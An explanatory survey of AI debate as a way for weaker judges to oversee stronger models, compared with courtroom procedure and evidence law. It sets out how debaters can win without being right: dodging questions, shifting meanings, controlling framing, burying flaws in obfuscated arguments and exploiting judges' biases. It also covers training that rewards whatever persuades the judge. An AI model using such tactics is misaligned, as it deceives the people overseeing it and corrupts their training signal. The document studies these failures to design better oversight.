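# Courtroom procedural rules for AI debate: which could make it harder to game, and do they help courts find the truth?

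## What is AI debate, and why compare it with a trial?

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing positions on a question before a judge, who decides which of them is right. The judge is either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. The verdict can be used just to pick an answer, but it is mainly intended for training, where the winner earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol for scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger AI system. A debate's protocol is its full set of rules, including who speaks when, what a debater may say and how the judge reaches a verdict.

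Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, settle disputed facts in a similar way. Two sides argue, and someone who was not there and usually knows less about the matter than they do decides between them. Over centuries, these courts have developed rules about who must prove what and what a jury may hear, partly because advocates will use whatever works on a jury. An AI debater that learns from a judge's verdicts is also pushed to use whatever works on the judge, so people who design debate protocols have reason to look at the courts' rules.

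### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an answer, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Someone has to supply the score, and Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. For the easiest tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. For still harder tasks, a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one, because the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle to spot.

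*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes large, complicated changes to a program's code. An expert could review every change during training, but this would be slow and the expert would miss things. If a supervisor rewards code that looks right, the system learns to write code that looks right, whether or not it is. Instead, a second AI system can review the code and point out flaws. Because the reviewer may be mistaken or dishonest, the first system can answer, and the two continue until their disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can let a second copy of the program reply, watch the two play to the end, and count the score.

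### One debate, step by step

In their worked example, two debaters named Alice and Bob answer the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. The debaters then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it does not believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

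The judge's opinion changes with almost every statement here, which is why the debate does not end when the judge feels sure. After the opening answers, the judge might have confidently chosen Bali, having forgotten about the passport. Each debater raises only the point it expects to decide the matter, so most of what could be said about the two places, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers, never comes up. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob should win.

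A single line of argument can therefore stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, provided that both debaters are good at choosing. Irving and colleagues make this exact by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Working alone, such a judge can settle a question q only if H(q) is enough. If one AI system may submit a supporting argument x, the answer is yes when some x exists with H(q, x) = 1. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

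∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice has at least one argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow in step with a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks single answers reaches NP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

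For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^20 (roughly a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false, and Bob points out which one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some addition and checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't fixed algorithms.

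They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six, and each had to declare its digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best, so the improvement does not come from giving the judge an easier choice. Without the duty to declare, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side's rate fell to 74.4%. So in this experiment, one procedural rule changed how often the truth won. The result tells us little about debates in ordinary language, though, because every pixel the judge saw was real, whereas a debater's statements can be false.

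### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model in this way on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. Alice writes a solution, and Bob, the critic (the debater assigned to attack the other's answer), writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight separate times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. To find out which replies to encourage, the training procedure freezes the debate at a randomly chosen turn, generates several replies from that point, and scores each one. Alice and Bob are the same model under different prompts, so training in either role updates the same parameters, while the judge stays fixed. At its best,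 the model solved about two percentage points more of the test problems than a model trained on the same judge's votes with no critic.

The reward doesn't depend on the answer key, so training strengthens whatever persuades the judge. This leads to truth only if Irving and colleagues' central claim holds, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In that case, false answers usually get caught, honest answers earn more reward, and the model becomes more honest. Otherwise, the same procedure trains the model to lie persuasively.

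*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) splits the condition into two requirements. First, when both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer may score higher than an honest one. Second, this must hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation, because they can't expose a flaw that only an unlimited opponent could find.

OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018) uses a simple game to show why lying might be harder than refuting a lie. Two people see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot. Bob's story has to fit facts he did not choose, and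 each detail he adds gives Alice something else to check. When OpenAI's staff played the game, the honest player tended to win. But the games were informal and concerned a concrete picture, where one pixel could settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment whether the claim holds in any other setting.

After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. Buhl and colleagues would still keep training the system while it is in use, so that it does not drift away from honesty.

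### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used both methods. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a factual claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and a human judge spoke after the two copies in each round. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict, answered the judge's questions, and then presented its final evidence.

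Judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews. That requirement makes the consultant a poor adviser, so the comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead had the consultant defend its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and in the debates a critic chose whether to agree with that solution. Debate still improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

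### The parts of a trial

A common-law trial has two parties. In a civil suit they are a claimant and a defendant, and in a criminal trial they are the prosecution and the accused. Their lawyers call witnesses, who say under oath what they saw or, if they are experts, what they conclude. Each side may question the other's witnesses. At the end the fact-finder decides what happened. The fact-finder may be a jury, but in many cases it is the trial judge, who presides.

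In a jury trial, the trial judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all, and the jury decides how credible it is and how much weight to give it. The UNC School of Government's *701.4 Preliminary Questions*, a guide for North Carolina's courts, describes this division. For example, the accused may say that the police forced a confession. Under the rule printed in Indiana University's *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions*, the trial judge must hear that dispute where the jury cannot. Jurors remain free to disbelieve the confession if the trial judge admits it, and should never learn that it exists if the trial judge does not.

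In the simplest form of AI debate, a single judge reads everything both debaters write and then decides. The judge's position is much like that of a trial judge sitting without a jury, who has to disregard whatever he or she has just ruled inadmissible.

### O'Keefe's proposal

Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then working at OpenAI, took up the idea in *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020). O'Keefe observed that many human debates have high stakes, but that parliaments and election campaigns are less concerned with truth than courts are and put few limits on what a speaker may say. Courts closely limit what may be said in order to help fallible human fact-finders.

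American federal law admits relevant evidence unless some rule excludes it, and evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions to this principle. The broadest, Rule 403, lets the trial judge exclude evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value. Probative value is how much the evidence should change a rational person's belief about the disputed fact, and unfair prejudice is its tendency to sway the fact-finder more than that, or in other ways. Narrower exceptions restrict using a person's bad character to show that they acted badly on this occasion, and using statements made outside court.

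O'Keefe suggested two uses for these exceptions. They form a catalogue, gathered over long experience, of arguments that tend to mislead people, so researchers could watch for the same kinds in AI debates. Designers could also build the exceptions into a protocol, either by training debaters not to make such arguments or by having a mediator screen them out before the debate's judge sees them, as a trial judge does for a jury. Both versions need something that can recognise a forbidden argument, which may be difficult if the debater is cleverer than the checker. O'Keefe's case also depends on the rules serving truth. A commenter on the post questioned this, and O'Keefe defended it, except for rules such as the privilege that protects talks between lawyer and client.

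Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the Kenton paper, summarised the post in issue #110 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research that he edited. He found the idea "eminently sensible". His one reservation was that evidence law is specialised to arguments about guilt and innocence and might not transfer, though he thought some general lessons should. The reservation is a little too narrow, since the federal rules also govern civil suits. But both kinds of trial are mostly about what happened in the past, whereas AI debaters may have to argue about whether a proof is valid.

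Interest in legal models has since widened. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which O'Keefe contributed, treats legal institutions as a possible blueprint for AI safety, with examples such as the law governing agents who act for others. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* draws on mediation instead of the trial and lets each AI system adopt the other's view when the evidence warrants it.

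### How a debater differs from a litigant

A litigant's side is fixed before the trial begins. Irving and colleagues' proposal lets debaters choose their answers, and even choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In their experiment with digits, however, they assigned one debater to lie. Some later protocols remove the freedom to choose. Kenton and colleagues' critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is correct, so its role is close to that of opposing counsel.

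A debater also does two jobs that a court gives to different people. Witnesses testify and lawyers argue, and what a lawyer says is not evidence. A debater asserts facts and argues from them in the same paragraph, so the judge has to separate the facts asserted from the argument. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, when they should have checked whether it was correct.

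Both sides of an AI debate can be copies of the same model, which gives them roughly equal ability. No court can promise that to a poor defendant facing a rich claimant. Irving and colleagues consider rough equality necessary because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. But a model that cannot see a mistake when arguing one side may well not see it when arguing the other. Copying also allows arrangements that have no counterpart in court, such as giving each turn to a fresh copy that has no stake in defending what earlier copies said.

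Designers can also rerun an AI debate with the speakers in a different order, collect eight verdicts on one exchange, or test a new rule on thousands of questions whose answers they already know. Courts hold most trials only once, and usually nobody learns for certain whether the verdict was right. A rule's effect on accuracy is therefore much easier to measure in AI debate than in court.

Rules affect an AI debater differently from a witness because the debater is retrained. A witness who fears prison for perjury weighs the risk and may still lie, whereas a penalty in training changes the debater itself, making the penalised behaviour rarer in later debates. But training can penalise only what the judge or the protocol detects. Over many thousands of debates before the same judge, it will also strengthen any trick that goes unnoticed.

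## How can a debater win without being right?

Training reinforces whatever wins, so designers need to know which tactics win regardless of the truth. Much of what they know comes from debates between people. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had human debaters stand in for capable AI systems, and *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes what went wrong. One debater had to defend the right answer to a tricky physics question honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any tactic. The team wanted judges unfamiliar with the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

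The early debates, in which the two sides took turns writing a few lines of free text, did not work reliably, even when able, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. The team was looking for failures to fix, so its account illustrates each trick but does not count how often it worked.

### Dodging the question

An honest debater hopes to get the opponent to commit to a claim and then show that it is false. The opponent's simplest defence is never to commit. In a debate about whether the water level changes when floating ice melts, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a new question about a different part of the honest debater's answer.

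A debater can dodge a question by asking for clarification, without saying anything false. Honest people ask for clarification too, and after a few such exchanges a judge struggles to remember which questions anyone has answered. Often the debaters just repeated their most compelling points in slightly different words and never identified what they disagreed about.

The team responded by structuring the debates. Each side set out its case as a few short claims, the other side objected to particular claims, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. But this created a new way to stall. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update*, the project's follow-up, that when the protocol chose at random who picked the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. The debate might then never reach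 a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. They therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose the topic.

### Shifting the meaning of a term

The structured format also made ambiguity easier to exploit, because a debater with 250 characters for a whole argument has no room to define terms. One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

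"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The argument's first step, that the iceberg's displacement increases, is true only of the ice alone. The second step, that the water rises if the iceberg displaces more, is true only of the ice and air together, because the ice alone can displace more just by taking up room that the air used to fill. When the honest debater challenges the first step, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice alone, and when the honest debater challenges the second, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice and the air.

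In the general pattern Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater asserts X, asserts that X implies Y, and concludes Y. But X is ambiguous, with one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. They compare this to the motte and bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but only in a sentence or two, and to a judge who has just learned what displacement is. This often failed. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever is vague, because honest debaters are also vague when space is short. The team's remedy was a form of cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know which step will be attacked.

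### Controlling the framing

A debater can also mislead using only true claims, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. In the holiday example, Bob could treat the choice between Alaska and Bali as a question about weather. Everything he said about temperatures might be correct, and the passport would never come up unless Alice changed the subject. If she only attacked his claims one by one, she would find nothing to refute.

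Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's account than when they presented their own and left the attacking to the opponent. They changed the format so that both sides wrote at the same time, and each had to argue for its own answer and could attack the other's. Later rules also let either side dispute which answer was better given everything in the round. This allows an honest debater to attack a misleading overall impression even if no single claim is wrong.

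### Burying the flaw in a long argument

Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from each of two pipes. The honest side gave a general argument that the distances are equal without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step, despite having written it. The team's rules counted an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

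Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, though they know or suspect that it is there. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, and relies on a test that can prove a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

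1. RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than X.
2. It has no factor of X or above, apart from itself.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always identify a false claim could find a factor of the number by asking again with different values of X, and the example assumes that neither debater can factor it.

The dishonest debater can likewise complain that a step in the honest side's proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. The judge then faces two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a hidden mistake. In this toy case a judge might learn to spot the trick, since the test is much easier to check than the factoring. Barnes and Christiano found the physics debates harder. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and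 it would look much like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they had only partly mapped already had more than 20 steps each, and an error in any one of many steps could make the whole argument fail.

Splitting the argument into smaller pieces does not solve the problem. In the prime-counting game described earlier, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and colleagues consider a counting game in which the debaters can count small ranges exactly but have to estimate large ones. Suppose Alice's total is too high by eight, and she spreads the excess evenly. Bob has to choose a half blindly, and her figure for that half is too high by only about four. After three choices it is too high by about one. By the time the range is small enough to check, her figure is probably correct, so Bob ends up challenging a true claim and loses.

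A debater can build such an argument without special knowledge by picking many sub-claims. Each one is probably true if the debater's answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and would support the answer if the judge accepted it. The debater never needs to know which sub-claims are false, so a rule against deliberate lies would not catch this tactic.

Dodging, ambiguity and framing all work by overloading the judge. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't find the flaw either, so nobody would point it out even to a more attentive judge. A rule on the burden of proof would decide whether the remaining doubt counts against the side that made the argument or the side that could not refute it.

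### Using style to exploit the judge's biases

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. The simplest way to do this is to change how the argument sounds without changing the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on people.

The debates were based on four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, one side accused a guest whose pointed heels dent carpets, and the other accused a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Each side recounted facts that favoured its case, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. The human judges read only the debate, not the story.

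Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to an opening point and measures everything else against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater reasons badly in one of seven familiar ways, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language that adds nothing to them.
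- **Length:** the debater says more, including a second reason for the accusation.

The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. There were two versions of each combination and one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between the first speaker's win rate when it used a manipulation (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%). In the unaltered debates, however, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts, more than when it used a manipulation. Only 72 people judged those debates, so this may be chance. Still, the experiment is better evidence that verdicts depend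 on which side uses a manipulation than that manipulation works better than plain argument.

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, each based on about 75 people. The length version also gave judges additional facts from the story, which a sensible judge should give some weight, so part of its estimated effect may not be bias.

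Liu and colleagues also filtered the debates before the experiment. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations already known to sway some AI judge, and jargon may have a smaller effect on average. Training also selects arguments for their effect on a judge, so the filtered debates may be more relevant than unfiltered ones. But Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use and did not study whether debaters discover them in training.

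The opponent's speeches stayed the same in the altered debates, so nobody pointed out when a debater was attacking a distorted claim. This probably also made the tricks more effective, because debate is supposed to rely on such replies.

The judges usually missed the manipulation. They reported noticing biased arguing in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the manipulated side. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Judges who were familiar with the particular trick were no less susceptible to it.

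Speaking order had a larger effect than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they named the culprit just over half the time, about as often as they would by guessing, whether or not the debate contained a manipulation.

### When the better advocate wins

AI judges respond to the quality of advocacy too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI set-ups, including two of the advocates, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and decided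 who should win.

Since chance determined which side each advocate argued, an advocate's identity should make no difference if only the merits count, and each should win about half its contests. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability, for a given pair of advocates, as the distance from that even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate won and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25. The lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 0.5. Averaged over all the pairs, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

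Competent human judges had disagreed on these cases, so there was no agreed right answer and the figures are not error rates. A stronger advocate may also win by raising a better legal point, which ought to move a judge. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having an advocate argue against itself, giving only one side a summary of the real case's arguments before it wrote its own. The informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle says that a judge should be open to persuasion, since otherwise letting the parties argue would be pointless, but should not be swayed by a skilled advocate.

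Low persuadability is not always good. A judge can score low because it holds to its own analysis, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses almost at random. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average persuadability scores when set to minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials. Even the most consistent judges changed theirs in 11%.

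The AI judges may have rewarded things that lawyers do not value. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But neither graduate put GPT-4o last, which the AI judges consistently found the least persuasive. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

Using copies of one model as debaters removes most of this difference in skill. But the judge can still be swayed by presentation, and a wrong answer may sometimes be easier to present well.

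### The courtroom rules aimed at each trick

Advocates and witnesses use most of these tricks too, and courts have rules relevant to each. The rules address framing least directly, mainly by letting each side tell its own story.

| Way of gaming a debate | Example | Courtroom rule aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Pretending not to understand a question about uneven ice | Cross-examination, in which the trial judge can order a witness to answer |
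| Shifting the meaning of a term | Using "the iceberg" for the ice alone, then for the ice and the air | Cross-examination, in which a lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier inconsistent statement |
| Controlling the framing | Treating the choice of a holiday as a question about weather | Each side's right to present its own case, with discovery so that it can prepare one |
| Burying the flaw in a long argument | Claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it | Burden of proof, which decides who loses when doubt remains |
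| Using style to exploit the judge's biases | Describing ordinary facts in forensic jargon | Exclusion of material whose unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value |

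## Do opposing advocates help a fact-finder reach the truth?

Cross-examination, discovery and the burden of proof all rely on two sides that want to win. Before borrowing any of them, designers of AI debate need to know whether opposing advocates help the fact-finder reach the truth. Lawyers have argued about this for well over a century, mostly by comparing two kinds of procedure. In adversarial systems the parties gather and present the evidence, while in the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe a neutral official does most of that work. There is little evidence to settle the question, largely because courts rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

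### Measuring accuracy when nobody knows the answer

One approach is to count exonerations, as Samuel Gross and colleagues did in 2014 to estimate how many people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. An exoneration is about as close as a real case comes to having a known answer. But it happens only if someone keeps investigating after the conviction, which is far more likely after a death sentence than after a burglary conviction. Exonerations also reveal only wrongful convictions, not wrongful acquittals, so a court that acquitted everyone would appear to make no mistakes by this measure.

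Another approach is to compare two fact-finders who heard the same case. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) compared juries' verdicts with the verdicts the trial judges would have given. Suppose the jury and the judge disagree in 20 cases out of 100. If every case has one right verdict, they made at least 20 mistakes between them. Their agreement in the other 80 cases is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because they heard the same witnesses and lawyers and may have been misled in the same way. They would agree in every case if the procedure always misled them both in the same way.

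In a mock trial, researchers can write the case themselves, so they know what happened, and can assign procedures at random. But mock trials are less realistic, because the participants are often students with nothing at stake and the researchers must decide which features make a trial "adversarial".

Mirjan Damaska, a scholar of comparative law, thought this drawback unavoidable. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), he argued that researchers could hardly ever establish what really happened in actual cases. He also asked what a verdict is supposed to be true about. A court can be right or wrong about a car's speed, but whether the driver was reckless depends partly on a legal standard, and calling that finding "true" means only that it fits the law. An experiment on accuracy should therefore test findings about speed, not recklessness.

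### Does partisan presentation correct for prejudice?

The best-known experiments took place at the University of North Carolina in the early 1970s. In a 1972 study, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked college students whether a man who had reacted violently to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. The students heard fifty short statements of fact, half of them favourable to the accused. One presenter read all fifty to some students, while for the rest a "prosecutor" read the damaging statements and a "defence" lawyer read the others. Beforehand, the researchers had prejudiced half of the students by reading them a series of cases, most of them involving unlawful violence.

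Who read the statements made no significant difference among students without this preparation, but the prejudiced students returned more guilty verdicts when a single presenter read everything. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggested that listeners discount partisans' accounts because they expect a slant, but are less critical of somebody who seems neutral.

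Damaska accepted the result but denied that it had anything to do with truth. With 25 statements on each side, there was no correct verdict to compare the students' answers with, and those who followed their prejudice may have been right. A procedure that prevents false convictions also doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of errors, because it may acquit more guilty people than it saves innocent ones. The students didn't have to decide whom to believe, since they were given the statements as established facts. In the continental system, the official who decides also asks the questions, but the students only listened under both procedures, so Damaska thought the experiment had compared two ways of delivering a closing speech.

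He proposed another test, in which researchers would film a staged incident, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact a viewer could observe. Witnesses, possibly including a planted liar, would watch the film. In some trials two lawyers would question the witnesses before a silent fact-finder, and in others the fact-finder would question them. The researchers would then check the fact-finder's conclusions against their list. Many AI debate experiments have a similar design, with a known answer, debaters who have seen the source and a judge who has not.

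### What partisan lawyers do to the evidence

The North Carolina group also studied how lawyers gather facts before trial. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students play lawyers in a similar case. On five occasions, the students could buy facts from the experimenter using points they wanted to keep, and each additional fact took more points than the last. Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half had instructions to help the court reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student which role the opposing lawyer had, and arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student bought to favour that student's side.

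This experiment only partly supported the long-standing claim by defenders of the adversarial system that partisans investigate more thoroughly. When just 25% of the facts were in their favour, partisans facing another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts, while neutral lawyers in the same position bought 21.5. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, partisans bought no more than neutral lawyers did.

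This uneven effort shifted the evidence the court heard towards the weaker side. When the evidence lawyers found was split 25–75, neutral pairs passed on the same split, but partisan pairs presented a split of about 36–64. Most of the shift comes from how many facts each side bought. The weaker side bought an average of 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about 7, helped its case. The stronger side bought an average of 17, of which about 13 helped. If each lawyer presents only helpful facts, the court hears 7 against 13, which is 35–65. If both sides had bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25–75.

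The extra search brings a court closer to the truth if the first facts to turn up were lopsided only by chance, but if they were representative, it makes the stronger case look weaker than it is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and their experiment cannot show which is more common in practice. In the experiment, partisans gave the court no more separate facts overall than neutral lawyers did. From evidence split 25–75, pairs of partisans presented about 18 facts and pairs of neutral lawyers about 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

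Diamond and Zeisel doubted that working lawyers would behave like these students. An overburdened public defender with a weak case may seek a good plea bargain and spend the time on a client with better prospects. An AI debater has no other clients, so the experiment may resemble AI debate more than legal practice in this respect, as long as the protocol lets the losing side search for longer.

They also objected that the experimenters' inquisitorial system was at times a parody. Real European trials have lawyers on both sides, who suggest evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. Some American trial judges also intervene a good deal. Finding that one extreme does better than the other in a laboratory therefore does little to rank the systems that countries actually use, and the best arrangement could lie between the two extremes.

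### Does the honest side know where to look?

An experiment that Michael Block and colleagues published in 2000 came closer to measuring accuracy, because one party, "Mr. Right", deserved to win and the other, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

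When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited his case, the inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately. The adversarial version did better on both counts when Mr. Right had a clue to what his opponent was hiding. Presumably, an honest opponent needs some clue to ask the right question, and once he has one, he has every reason to pursue it.

Michael Block and Jeffrey Parker separately examined the cases in which the decisive fact never emerged. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (2000), they report that adversarial decision makers were more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the money at stake equally. When they published the study in 2004, they added that the inquisitorial decisions in these cases were also more accurate. When one party is entirely in the right, an equal split is always partly wrong,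 even though it may look fair.

### The economic case for advocates

Economists have nevertheless found reasons for using partisans. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole set out an influential one in 1999. In their model, an official can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or do neither. There may be evidence for A and evidence for B, and finding either takes effort. Nobody can observe that effort, so an investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision.

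An official choosing between policy A, policy B and the status quo could hire one investigator to look for evidence on both policies. If the investigator finds evidence for both, the official keeps the status quo, which would also have happened if the investigator had done nothing. Paying for that outcome therefore rewards idleness, while paying only for a change of policy tempts the investigator to hide the evidence for one side. Hiring two advocates solves this problem, because one is paid if A is chosen and the other if B is chosen, so each has a reason to look for evidence.

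The argument transfers quite well to AI debate, where the reward also depends on a verdict. But it assumes that people can conceal evidence but cannot fake it, so it doesn't cover a debater who invents facts.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. In the model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can learn from a party's silence when that party should have had evidence to show.

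Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben are equally likely to be in the right. When Ann is right she can prove it 90% of the time, and when Ben is right he can prove it 30% of the time. Neither can forge a proof. The arbitrator should find for Ann if she produces a proof and for Ben otherwise. This rule gives the right result in 90% of the cases Ann ought to win and all of the cases Ben ought to win, or 95% overall. Suppose instead that the arbitrator investigates alone and finds the proof 60% of the time, the average of the parties' chances. The arbitrator can only guess in the other 40% of cases and will be right in half of them, so the overall accuracy is 80%.

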